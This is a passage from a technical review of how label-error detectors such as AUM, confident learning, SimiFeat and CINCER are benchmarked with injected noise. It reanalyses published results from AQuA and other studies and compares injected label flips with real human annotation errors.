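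The average flip rate equals the nominal rate only in the middle of the range, though *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points* gives the two as equal. The gap was modest in the original experiments by Xia and colleagues, which started at a nominal 10%. It is much larger in AQuA, whose lowest rate above zero is 2%. If AQuA's program follows the published algorithm, the instance-dependent test at that rate has more than four times as many errors as the uniform one. A random detector would then have a precision of 8.8% on the instance-dependent test and 2% on the uniform test.

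Small changes to the program also affect the average flip rate. If it sets negative draws to zero instead of discarding them, a nominal rate of 2% becomes an average of 5.1%. An upper limit on the flip rates lowers the average, so a nominal rate of 40% with a limit of 50% would give an average of 37.1%.

AQuA's scores suggest another discrepancy at 40%, where truncation has no effect. On the card fraud data, SimiFeat has a weighted F1 of 0.450 under uniform noise in one experiment, exactly what a detector would score by flagging nothing when 40% of labels are wrong. Under instance-dependent noise at the same nominal rate, its score is 0.393. If SimiFeat flagged nothing there either, about 45% of the labels were wrong. The simplest safeguard against all these problems is to count the labels that corruption actually changed and report that number.

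### Wrong labels from a model's predictions

Ma and colleagues replace the random projection with a classifier trained on the clean test set. They apply it to the training images, which it has not seen. For each image they drop the true class from the predicted probabilities, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and use them to choose the wrong label. The errors now fall on classes that the classifier confuses with the true class, and they can differ between two images of the same class.

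Ma and colleagues describe the method as using the model's predictions and uncertainty, but the flip rates still come from the truncated normal distribution. Removing the true class also discards most of the information about uncertainty, as two hypothetical images of class A show:

| | A | B | C | B after rescaling | C after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
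| Ambiguous image | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The classifier is almost certain about the first image and wrong about the second, yet both have the same average risk of being mislabeled and the same probabilities for each wrong label. The method is better than random projections for choosing which wrong label an image gets, but not for choosing which images get one.

Simulated annotators can also make the chance of an error depend on the example. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) aims for labels that depend on both the example and the annotator, with more errors on blurred images and fewer from experts. In generators of this type, several classifiers of varying quality supply the labels, and an image on which they disagree is more likely to be mislabeled.

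Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, object that such generators leave the cause of each error unclear. Their program instead damages the input by blurring an image, lowering its contrast or adding specks, at one of three levels of severity. A pool of different classifiers then labels the damaged version, and the average of their probabilities gives the distribution of labels. A dog at low contrast loses the details of its fur and snout and starts to resemble a black cat, and specks can close the open top of a handwritten 4 so that it resembles a 9. For tables, the program deletes or distorts values.

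An optional first step keeps only examples that every classifier labels correctly before the damage, so that any later disagreement comes from the damage alone. This gives a clearer experiment but removes the naturally ambiguous examples on which people often make mistakes. On CIFAR-10, some types of damage produce label distributions closer to those of the human annotators in CIFAR-10H than an existing synthetic benchmark does. How closely the distributions match depends on the type and severity of the damage. Errors should be easier to find when the detector gets the original image instead of the damaged one, because the original contains details that the classifiers could not use.

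### Flip rates that rise with difficulty

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) provides a direct way to put more errors on hard examples while keeping the noise rate fixed. Uy built the method to study active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label next, but it would also work for testing detectors. It applies to two classes and has three steps.

First, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) predicts the class of each example by cross-validation on clean labels. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the positive class, the difficulty is $d_i=1-|2p_i-1|$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split. Second, each example gets the flip rate

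$$q_i=\rho+\gamma\,(d_i-\bar d),\qquad \gamma=0.9\,\min\left\{\frac{\rho}{\bar d},\ \frac{0.45-\rho}{1-\bar d}\right\},$$

where $\rho$ is the nominal noise rate and $\bar d$ the average difficulty. Third, the program flips each label with probability $q_i$.

Deviations from the average difficulty add up to zero, so the average flip rate is exactly $\rho$. The two terms in the minimum keep every rate above zero and below 45%, so the rates don't need to be truncated. For example, if the average difficulty is 0.2 and the nominal rate is 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.39, and the flip rate ranges from 2% for the easiest examples to 42% for the hardest.

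At high noise rates, the cap also weakens the link between an example's difficulty and its chance of being flipped. At a nominal 30%, the same data give flip rates of 27% for the easiest examples and 44% for the hardest, which is much closer to uniform noise. Comparing results across noise rates would therefore mix the effect of more noise with the effect of this weaker link.

The cap also excludes cases like the huskies in the snow. Uy presents the difficulty score as a construct of the simulation rather than a measurement of human disagreement. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about earlier generators, including one that puts errors near the boundary between classes and one that gives different groups different noise rates. These generators' statistical assumptions make theoretical results easier to derive.

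### Labels from dissenting annotators

Datasets with several labels per example offer a supply of errors that people really made. Goswami and colleagues describe three generators from a 2022 paper by Chong, Hong and Manning on finding label errors with language models:

- **Dissenting label** replaces randomly chosen final labels with a label from someone who disagreed. This imitates poor quality control.
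- **Dissenting worker** picks an annotator and substitutes that person's answer wherever it differs from the final label. It repeats this with other annotators until it reaches the requested noise rate, and so preserves each person's habits.
- **Crowd majority** combines all the individual answers and uses the result where it differs from the final label. These errors are systematic, because many people made the same mistake.

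Human judgement determines which examples are mislabeled and which wrong labels they get, so these are the most realistic of the injected errors. But few datasets include the individual annotators' answers, and the supply of errors is finite. In CIFAR-10N, the noise rate cannot exceed that of the worst label set, about 40%. Benchmarks using this method also still treat the final label as the truth, even where the dissenting annotator was right. AQuA includes all three generators, but Goswami and colleagues left experiments with them for future work.

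### When similar models make and find the errors

Most detectors rely on a trained classifier, and so do several of these generators. If the two classifiers resemble each other, the test may be biased for or against the detector.

When a generator uses a classifier to choose wrong labels, a detector with a similar model has more trouble finding the errors. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.60 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fish". With "cat" excluded, the generator picks "dog" as the wrong label 88% of the time. A detector whose model gives the same probabilities assigns "dog" a loss of 1.05. A detector whose model swaps the values for "dog" and "fish" assigns it a loss of 3.0, so the error stands out more, even though this model is no more accurate on the photograph.

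Where the errors occur has the opposite effect. Suppose a generator rates 200 of 1,000 photographs as hard and flips 40% of their labels, compared with 2.5% of the rest. This produces 100 errors, 80 of them on hard photographs. A score that only separates hard photographs from easy ones, without using the recorded labels, has an AUROC of 0.83. Flagging 100 of the hard photographs at random gives an expected precision of 40%, four times the chance level. A detector whose model is similar to the generator's benefits in the same way, because its predictions are uncertain for the same photographs.

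Part of that benefit is legitimate, since people also make more errors on hard examples. But a photograph that is hard for a small neural network may be easy for a person, and the detector then gets credit for predicting another network's behaviour. Uy reduces this risk by measuring difficulty with a random forest and testing a different kind of model, logistic regression. In only one of three datasets, difficulty-dependent noise reduced the advantage of active learning more than uniform noise did. Uy lists how closely the forest matches the tested model as one possible reason. To measure this bias for detectors, an experimenter could generate the noise twice, using two dissimilar models and the same realised noise rate, and check whether the detectors' ranking changes.

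## Experiments that inject several kinds of noise

An experiment can show that the structure of the noise changes which detector is best only if it injects several kinds of noise into the same data and keeps everything else fixed. The paper that introduced AUM in 2020 did this with uniform and pair-flip noise. AQuA, published in 2023, used four kinds of noise on 16 datasets.

### AUM under uniform and pair-flip noise

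Pleiss and colleagues first tested AUM with uniform noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 95,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They compared it with INCV, which filters the data by repeated cross-validation, and with two methods that, like DivideMix, fit a pair of curves to the losses. AUM had the highest precision and recall in most settings, and both stayed at 90% or more when the noise was heavy. Every method had the most difficulty on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with little noise.

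With pair-flip noise at a rate of 20%, AUM still had high precision and recall. At 30% and 40%, AUM and the two loss-based methods had low recall.

Pleiss and colleagues also measured how well a network classified new photographs after each method had dealt with the noise. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Method | Approach | Uniform 20% | Pair-flip 20% | Uniform 40% | Pair-flip 40% |
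|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | removes flagged examples | 9.8 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 41.3 |
| INCV | filters by cross-validation | 10.5 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| D2L | blends labels with predictions | 12.3 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 23.6 |
| L-DMI | uses a noise-tolerant loss | 14.1 | 13.3 | 20.4 | 16.0 |
| Random weighting | weights examples at random | 16.5 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 34.8 |
| Data Parameters | learns weights for examples and classes | 17.9 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
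| DY-Bootstrap | fits curves to losses, blends labels | 20.6 | 22.1 | 31.2 | 40.6 |
| Bootstrap | blends labels with predictions | 22.4 | 23.8 | 37.4 | 45.0 |
| Standard training | none | 25.0 | 23.7 | 43.3 | 43.7 |

At 20% noise, the detectors rank almost the same under uniform and pair-flip noise, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. At 40%, the correlation falls to 0.60 and AUM drops from first place to sixth. Someone who chose AUM based on the uniform test would have a test error of 41.3% under pair-flip noise, 25 percentage points higher than with the best method.

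This is good evidence that the structure of the noise can change how methods rank when noise is heavy. It is less direct evidence about detectors, because most methods in the table never produce a list of suspected errors, and test error depends on the training procedure as well as on detection. The actual noise rates may also differ slightly, because the paper does not make clear whether a uniform draw could return the correct class. If it could, only 36% of labels were wrong in the uniform test at 40%.

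The failure also comes from AUM's threshold, which falls far below the margins of pair-flipped labels; the ranking may not be at fault. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that artificial errors designed for this kind of noise might give a better threshold. A test with a fixed budget would have shown whether AUM still ranked the mislabeled examples at the top.

They doubt that such systematic noise is common in practice, since AUM reduced test error on real datasets. On Clothing1M, for example, removing the flagged photographs lowered the error from 33.5% to 29.6%. But about 38% of the labels in that dataset are wrong and AUM flagged only 10.7% of the photographs, so even if every flag was correct, it found only 28% of the errors. Its recall was therefore low on this real dataset, as it was with pair-flips.

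### AQuA's design and headline results

In AQuA, Goswami and colleagues compared AUM, confident learning, SimiFeat and CINCER. CINCER is designed to work with an expert. It picks out suspicious examples by their margin, asks the expert to relabel them, and shows training examples that explain the suspicion. The 16 datasets in the results cover images, text, tables and time series, with two or three classifiers for each type of data. Goswami and colleagues injected uniform, pair-flip (which they call "asymmetric"), class-dependent and instance-dependent noise at nominal rates of 2%, 10% and 40%.

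SimiFeat came first overall, closely followed by CINCER, and confident learning came last. Uniform and pair-flip noise appeared easiest to detect, while class-dependent and instance-dependent noise appeared much harder. On images, all the detectors except confident learning performed about equally well, but on tabular data AUM did significantly worse than CINCER and SimiFeat. The difference between CINCER and AUM disappeared when Goswami and colleagues used accuracy instead of weighted F1.

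The following weighted F1 values, in percent, are averages of the published scores over the 16 datasets. The last column is the average share of labels each detector flagged.

| Detector | Uniform | Pair-flip | Class-dependent | Instance-dependent | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | 78.4 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 6.1% |
| CINCER | 79.0 | 76.7 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 13.3% |
| AUM | 75.5 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.1% |
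| Confident learning | 53.7 | 53.6 | 57.3 | 52.4 | 57.4% |

CINCER has a slightly higher average than SimiFeat under uniform noise. SimiFeat still comes first in AQuA's overall comparison, which ranks the detectors on each dataset and then averages the ranks.

The order on individual datasets seems to depend heavily on the noise. Compared with uniform noise, the best detector is different on three of the 16 datasets under pair-flip noise, on five under instance-dependent noise and on ten under class-dependent noise. The most striking case is PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits recorded as pen movements:

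| Detector | Uniform | Class-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| CINCER | 89.0 | 44.9 |
| AUM | 75.8 | 46.7 |
| SimiFeat | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Confident learning | 23.1 | 53.5 |

On the card fraud data, confident learning ranks last under uniform noise and first under each of the other three kinds. Most of the reversals have an explanation other than the kind of noise, so these results are not strong evidence against testing with uniform flips alone.

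### What a detector scores by flagging nothing

If a detector flags nothing at a noise rate $p$, its F1 for wrong labels is zero. For correct labels, its recall is 1 and its precision is $1-p$, which gives an F1 of $2(1-p)/(2-p)$. Correct labels make up a share $1-p$ of the data, so the weighted F1 is

$$\frac{2(1-p)^2}{2-p}.$$

The baseline scores 97.0 at a noise rate of 2%, 85.3 at 10% and 45.0 at 40%, for an average of 75.8. Under uniform noise, AUM scores between 75.0 and 76.0 on 15 of the 16 datasets, regardless of the type of data or number of classes. SimiFeat's average is less than three points above the baseline, and confident learning's is 22 points below it.

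Goswami and colleagues do not report recall in their appendix, but the share of labels flagged limits how high it could be. AUM flagged 1.1% of the labels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across datasets. Even if every flag was correct, it therefore found fewer than 3% of the errors at 40% noise and at most 11% at 10% noise.

The scores also indicate how many of those flags were correct. The table compares AUM's results on the card fraud data with those of three hypothetical detectors.

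| Noise rate | Flags nothing | Flags a random 1% | Flags 1%, all errors | AUM, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.0 | 96.6 | 98.8 | 96.5–96.6 |
| 10% | 85.3 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 85.0–85.1 |
| 40% | 45.0 | 45.6 | 47.2 | 45.6–45.9 |

AUM did about as well as a detector that flags 1% of the labels at random. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where AUM had precision and recall of at least 90% under heavy uniform noise. The share of labels flagged was nearly constant, which suggests that AQuA flagged a fixed 1% of each dataset instead of deriving a threshold from an invented class. But a fixed share would explain only the low recall, because even a short list should contain mostly errors if the ranking is good.

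### Confident learning's last place

Goswami and colleagues attribute confident learning's poor results to its flagging 57% of the labels on average. The scores suggest a more specific reason. Suppose a detector's predictions are unrelated to the examples. With $c$ equally common classes, a prediction matches the recorded label with probability $1/c$, so the detector accepts a random $1/c$ of the labels and flags the rest. The table compares the scores such a detector would get with confident learning's results under uniform noise on PenDigits, which has ten classes, and IMDb, a set of film reviews with two classes.

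| Noise rate | Ten classes, random | PenDigits | Two classes, random | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.9 | 17.4–17.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 10% | 18.0 | 17.9–19.5 | 59.5 | 59.5–59.7 |
| 40% | 32.4 | 32.3–33.0 | 50.5 | 50.4–50.6 |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. A weak classifier is unlikely to explain it, since one of the networks used on PenDigits reached a weighted F1 of 95.8 on the test set without injected noise. The program may have shuffled the examples between prediction and scoring, so that labels were compared with predictions for other examples. This would also explain why AUM's flags look random. The published tables are not enough to confirm this, but they show that confident learning's flags carried almost no information in these runs.

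AQuA is therefore not good evidence that confident learning or AUM is a poor detector. It is informative mainly about SimiFeat and CINCER, which clearly beat the baseline in many runs. With one network on PenDigits, for example, CINCER scored 91.2 at 40% uniform noise, more than twice the score for flagging nothing.

### Card fraud: a reversal without a change in noise

The card fraud dataset has only two classes, so uniform and pair-flip noise are the same. Yet confident learning scores lowest of the four detectors under uniform noise (73.3) and highest under pair-flip noise (80.0). This change in rank must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs.

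Such differences can be large. At 40% noise, confident learning's three scores on this dataset are 40.6, 20.6 and 40.6 in the uniform test and 60.3, 52.0 and 60.4 in the pair-flip test. SimiFeat scores 67.6 and 45.0 with the same classifier on the mushroom data, which also has two classes. Goswami and colleagues ran most experiments with a single random seed, so the tables contain no direct estimate of this variation. The six two-class datasets provide an indirect estimate. On these datasets, scores averaged over noise rates and classifiers still differ between the two nominally different tests by up to 2.2 points for SimiFeat and 6.7 for confident learning.

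The card fraud data also show why a benchmark needs simple baselines. Only 0.17% of the payments are fraudulent, so after random flips almost every "fraud" label is wrong. A rule that flags every "fraud" label as wrong, without using any payment data, would have a weighted F1 of about 99.8 at each of the three noise rates. SimiFeat had the best average under uniform noise, at 78.1.

### PenDigits: almost no errors or almost all

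AQuA's class-dependent noise has the error rate of the classifier it imitates, whatever the nominal rate. The PenDigits scores, split by classifier, show this effect at a nominal rate of 10%. The last row estimates the share of wrong labels, assuming that the detectors with the most extreme scores flagged almost nothing.

| | ResNet-1D | Fully convolutional network | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimiFeat | 99.0 | 58.7 | 64.4 |
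| AUM | 98.2 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| CINCER | 97.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Confident learning | 19.3 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| Estimated noise rate | 1% | 84% | 90% |

PatchTST, a time-series forecasting network, did not learn to classify the digits. Its weighted F1 on the clean test set was 2.0, about what a classifier would get by always choosing the same digit. Using its mistakes as a transition matrix therefore mislabeled about nine in ten examples.

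A detector that flags everything has a weighted F1 of 85.3 when 90% of labels are wrong and 76.7 when 84% are wrong. Confident learning scored 82.2 and 80.1 in these two cases because it flagged most of the data, as it also did when there were few errors. AUM and CINCER scored close to zero because they flagged few labels or none. The reversal in the averages comes from the runs with such extreme noise, which make up five of the nine. With ResNet-1D, confident learning remains far behind the other three.

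The class-dependent test on a set of chest X-rays contained no label errors when the classifier was ResNet-18. SimiFeat scored 100 by flagging nothing. AUM scored 99.5 at a nominal noise rate of 10%, which is the score a detector gets by flagging 1% of a clean dataset.

In AQuA's class-dependent tests, the realised noise rate ranges from zero to about 95%, so the results do not support the conclusion that class-dependent noise is harder to detect than uniform noise. They also provide little evidence about confusion between similar classes, which this type of noise was meant to imitate.

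### How much harder was instance-dependent noise?

AUM's average falls from 75.5 under uniform noise to 69.4 under instance-dependent noise. The structure of the noise is very unlikely to explain the drop, because AUM's flags look random in both cases.

Two detectors that flagged nothing reveal how many labels were wrong. With a network called FastViT on CIFAR-10, confident learning and SimiFeat have identical scores at every noise rate. Under uniform noise, these are 97.0, 85.1 and 44.6, almost exactly the values for flagging nothing. Under instance-dependent noise, both score 90.6, 78.8 and 39.7. Solving the baseline formula for $p$ gives the realised rates:

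| Nominal rate | 2% | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated realised rate | 6.3% | 14.5% | 44.4% |
| Rate expected from the published algorithm | 8.8% | 12.9% | 40.0% |
| Score for flagging nothing | 90.6 | 78.8 | 39.7 |

The estimates differ from what the published algorithm should produce, so AQuA's code probably does not follow it exactly. In any case, the instance-dependent tests contained more errors than the uniform ones at the same nominal rate, and about three times as many at the lowest rate.

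The average score for the baseline, which flags nothing, falls 6.1 points, from 75.8 to 69.7. AUM and SimiFeat each lose 6.0 points, and CINCER loses 7.2. The higher noise rate alone can therefore explain nearly all of the apparent difficulty. SimiFeat's lead over the baseline is about the same in both tests, while CINCER's shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.1. Given the variation on the two-class datasets, a change that small could be due to chance.

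These averages could still hide a real effect of instance-dependent noise, since equal leads at different noise rates do not mean equally good detection. But AQuA's generator chooses which examples to mislabel without regard to their features, so this test could not show what happens when errors fall on hard examples.

### Pair-flip noise does make detection harder

Uniform and pair-flip noise have the same realised rate in AQuA, so they should not differ on datasets with two classes. CINCER's results closely match this prediction. Its average falls by 3.7 points from uniform to pair-flip noise on the ten datasets that Goswami and colleagues list as having more than two classes, but by less than 0.1 on the six two-class datasets. SimiFeat's average falls by 2.0 points on the first group and 0.7 on the second.

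The loss occurs almost entirely when noise is heavy, as these averages over three classifiers show:

| Dataset | CINCER, 10%: uniform / pair-flip | CINCER, 40%: uniform / pair-flip | SimiFeat, 40%: uniform / pair-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4 / 76.4 | 65.2 / 57.5 | 51.9 / 47.4 |
| Dry beans (seven varieties) | 94.8 / 94.6 | 83.5 / 63.9 | 57.4 / 54.8 |
| Heartbeats (MIT-BIH) | 92.1 / 91.8 | 76.5 / 60.4 | 62.5 / 49.7 |
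| PenDigits | 93.5 / 93.5 | 76.2 / 58.5 | 53.9 / 51.7 |

At 10% noise, the kind of flip changes CINCER's results by at most a point. At 40%, pair-flips lower them by 8 to 20 points. This is consistent with the small log-odds gap of pair-flip noise at that rate, and with the AUM experiments, where pair-flips did little damage at 20% and a great deal at 40%.

The effect also appears in networks trained after cleaning. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 40% uniform noise, removing the examples that CINCER flagged raised the weighted F1 on the test set from 50.4 to 64.7. Under pair-flip noise, the score rose only from 50.1 to 53.2. Across all the experiments, Goswami and colleagues found no significant difference between training on uncleaned data and training after cleaning with SimiFeat, CINCER or AUM. They attribute this to the robustness of neural networks. For AUM, a simpler reason is that removing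 a random 1% of the data changes very little.

Of the two working detectors in the table, CINCER beats SimiFeat on all four datasets at 40% noise, whether the noise is uniform or pair-flip. Its lead on PenDigits, however, shrinks from 22 points under uniform noise to 7 under pair-flip noise.

The noise rate, by contrast, does reverse their order. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both detectors face the same kind of noise in each row:

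| Noise | SimiFeat | CINCER |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 10% | 89.1 | 80.7 |
| Uniform, 40% | 47.3 | 67.2 |
| Pair-flip, 10% | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 48.5 | 59.2 |

SimiFeat leads by more than eight points at 10% noise, but at 40% CINCER leads by 20 points under uniform noise and 11 under pair-flip noise. This is probably partly because CINCER flagged more than twice as many labels as SimiFeat on average, which lowers precision when errors are rare and raises recall when they are common. These scores therefore cannot show which detector ranks the errors better. Pickler and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every detector the same budget.

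## Experiments that set injected noise against real errors

Testing on injected errors identifies the best detector for real errors only if the same detectors are best at finding both. Checking this requires comparable data with both kinds of error and a record of where the real ones are. George and colleagues made the comparison for text and tabular data, and Pickler and colleagues for photographs.

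### Labelling rules against uniform flips

George and colleagues used 19 datasets, ten of text and nine of tabular data, with between 1,900 and 200,000 examples each. Fifteen have two classes and the rest have four to seven. Every dataset comes with correct labels and a set of labelling rules, short programs that label data automatically. One rule for film reviews, quoted in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, labels any review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. When several rules applied to an example, George and colleagues took a majority vote and broke ties at random. They dropped examples that no rule covered, which removed 60% of one collection of text messages.

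Errors from such rules are instance-dependent. A review that calls a film "anything but pleasant" gets the wrong label, and so does every similar review. For comparison, George and colleagues took the same training examples and, with 30% probability, gave each one a label drawn at random from all the classes.

George and colleagues tested ten detectors, including AUM, confident learning, TracIn and AGRA, with two types of base model: a linear model with added non-linear features, and gradient-boosted trees. In each run, the detector ranked the training examples, the most suspect share was removed, and a new classifier was trained on the rest. They tried 12 settings for the detector's model, 12 for the final classifier and ten removal shares from 0% to 90%. The benchmark required training about three million models.

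The main result of each run was the final classifier's loss on correctly labelled test data. To compare results across datasets, George and colleagues rescaled this loss so that training on all the noisy data scores 200 and training on only the correctly labelled examples scores 100. A detector that scores 150 therefore achieves half the improvement that perfect filtering would bring.

Filtering generally worked less well on rule errors than on uniform flips. George and colleagues also plotted each detector's score on each dataset under one kind of noise against its score under the other, and saw no clear correlation. They conclude that success on uniform flips may not carry over to practical use.

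This is a serious warning, but the two tests had different noise rates. On the two-class datasets, the 30% reassignment made only about 15% of all labels wrong. The rules mislabeled between 3% and 50% of examples, averaging 21% on the two-class datasets. They produced more errors than the uniform test on 13 of the 19 datasets, which could explain part of the extra difficulty. The rules' error rate also varied between datasets while the uniform rate hardly changed, which alone would weaken a correlation.

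The plot also mixes differences between datasets with differences between detectors. Someone choosing a detector needs to know whether detectors keep the same order within a dataset, and the correlation across all the combinations could be weak whether or not they do. George and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but they have published the raw results, so others could calculate one for each dataset.

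Detectors may not have a stable ranking even on rule errors. In a second test, George and colleagues corrected the 10% of labels that each detector rated most likely to be wrong. Most detectors did better than choosing labels at random, and AGRA did well most consistently, but the results overlapped so much that the best detector probably varied between datasets. If the ranking does change from one real dataset to the next, no single test with injected noise could predict it.

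The rescaled loss is also an indirect measure of detection. George and colleagues found only a mild correlation between a detector's AUROC and the loss of the classifier trained on the data it filtered. One likely reason is that detectors removed too many examples from small classes, where each correct example matters more. But removing the same share of examples from every class made little difference on most datasets.

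### Choosing a threshold without clean labels

Researchers usually choose the share of examples to remove by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on a validation set, which is data held back from training for this purpose. George and colleagues did this with a clean validation set and again with one that had the same kind of errors as the training data.

Filtering usually gave a better classifier than training on all the data when the validation labels were clean. When they were noisy, filtering brought no improvement, and the procedure usually removed nothing.

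For example, annotators label 80% of the huskies in the snow as "wolf" in both the training and validation sets. A classifier trained on all the data learns to assign "wolf" a probability of 0.8 for these images, while one trained after perfect filtering might assign "husky" a probability of 0.95.

| Training data | P(husky) | Loss on noisy labels | Loss on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
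| Correctly labelled examples only | 0.95 | 2.41 | 0.05 |

The better classifier looks nearly five times worse on the noisy labels. Accuracy is misleading in the same way, since predicting "wolf" matches 80% of the labels.

Under uniform noise, the problem depends on whether classifiers are compared by loss or by accuracy. Suppose that 15% of labels are wrong in a two-class dataset. A classifier that gives every true class a probability of 0.85 has a loss of 0.42 on the noisy labels, while a more confident one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.70. The loss, which George and colleagues used, therefore still favours the unfiltered data. But uniform flips lower every classifier's accuracy in a predictable way, so the classifier with the higher true accuracy also has the higher expected accuracy on noisy labels. A user could therefore successfully tune a detector using accuracy on noisy labels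 in a uniform test, then find that the same procedure fails on real errors.

George and colleagues add that if filtering only works with a clean validation set, its owner could instead train on that set directly, perhaps with a method that combines a small trusted dataset and a large untrusted one.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, published in November 2025, examines how to make better use of a few clean labels. It uses the same 19 datasets but covers only the rule errors. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the examples it rates 70% likely to be spam are spam. Models trained on unbalanced data are often too unsure of the rare class, which makes correct labels of that class look suspect.

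The study used half of the validation set to calibrate the model's probabilities before computing the noise scores. It tested four detectors: AUM, the loss, and two that use models trained on different subsets of the data. In the collection of text messages, about 10% of which are spam, the five labels that AUM ranked as most suspect without calibration were all "spam", and three of them were correct. With calibration, the list also included spam messages that the rules had labelled as legitimate.

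Calibration on clean labels significantly lowered the final classifier's loss for all four detectors. A few dozen labels were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. Kuan and Mueller's simpler class adjustment had little or no effect.

When the calibration labels also contained rule errors, the calibrated detectors did better than the originals about as often as they did worse. This result doesn't support the paper's claim that calibration is beneficial whatever the noise in the calibration set. The gain from clean calibration labels also needs qualifying, because the uncalibrated detectors could not use those labels. The comparison also relied on clean validation labels to choose what share of the data to remove, so it leaves the original problem unsolved.

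### Real photographs at a fixed budget

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 versions of detectors in 17 settings. To avoid choosing a threshold, they had each detector flag as many examples as there were errors. Within each setting, all the detectors used the same type of network and the same training options, which they chose using noisy validation labels, as someone without clean data would have to.

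The table gives the percentage of errors that each of eight of the in-sample detectors missed. The first five columns cover the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the last four contain real errors. "Bounded loss" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction and the label. At any one epoch it ranks labels in the same order as the loss, but it has a maximum, so one bad epoch cannot dominate the average.

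| Noise score | Uniform 20% | Uniform 50% | Pair-flip 20% | CIFAR-10N aggregate (9%) | CIFAR-10N worst (40%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, last epoch | 9.0 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Margin, last epoch | 9.4 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 30.5 | 46.2 |
| Mean loss | 7.5 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 26.3 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Mean bounded loss | 7.6 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 25.6 | 16.2 | 31.9 | 33.8 |
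| Mean margin | 7.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Disagreement count | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Averaged-probability loss | 7.6 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Averaged-probability margin | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Random flags | 80.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 91.0 | 59.8 | 61.7 | 81.5 |

Pickler and colleagues recommend the averaged-probability margin as the most reliable choice. It has the lowest missed-error rate on both CIFAR-10N sets and on Clothing1M, and is close to the best under injected noise. But its performance on uniform flips does not reliably predict how many real errors it will find, since it missed 7.2% of the errors in the 20% uniform test and between 12.6% and 35.1% of the real ones.

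On the worst set of CIFAR-10N, the averaged-probability margin missed 12.6% of the human errors, about twice the share it missed in the two uniform tests (7.2% and 5.7%). The noise rate does not explain this gap, because the set's rate of 40% lies between those of the uniform tests. The photographs and the type of network are also the same, so this is good evidence that human errors are harder to find than uniform flips.

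No injected-noise test has a rate near the aggregate set's 9%. The aggregate set's missed-error rate of 23.4% is higher than the worst set's mostly because the aggregate set has a smaller budget. As a fraction of what random flagging would miss, the rate is 26% for the aggregate set and 21% for the worst set. The same calculation gives 9% for the 20% uniform test, 43% for Food-101N and 46% for Clothing1M. Mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels may also account for up to about five points of the aggregate set's 23.4%.

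On Clothing1M, the detectors missed some errors that no method that learns from the recorded labels could have found. Pickler and colleagues observed that most detectors did no better than chance in the class where 89% of labels are wrong.

Under uniform noise, a detector performs about equally well with the loss or the margin. Averaged over epochs, the margin missed 0.5 points fewer errors than the loss at 20% uniform noise, but 7.3 points fewer under pair-flips. It also missed fewer errors on the aggregate set (by 2.5 points), the worst set (4.1) and Clothing1M (3.0). Pickler and colleagues take this as a sign that real errors, like pair-flips, usually involve only a few similar classes. On Food-101N, however, the loss did better by 1.6 points.

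The contrast is sharper with more classes. On CIFAR-100, mean loss and the averaged-probability margin missed nearly the same share of uniform flips at a 20% noise rate (9.8% and 9.5%), but under pair-flips mean loss missed 47.1% and the margin missed 17.7%. Pickler and colleagues did not test CIFAR-100N, so it is unclear which result is closer to what the detectors would miss among human errors in the same photographs.

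Mean loss is weak partly because of which epochs it averages. In a further experiment, Pickler and colleagues used known answers for 5% of the training data to choose which epochs to include. This cut the missed-error rate of mean loss from 17.1% to 12.8% on the worst set and from 15.9% to 7.5% under pair-flips. The averaged-probability margin improved much less, from 12.6% to 11.4% and from 6.1% to 5.2%, but still missed fewer errors in both cases.

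### Which injected test predicts the order?

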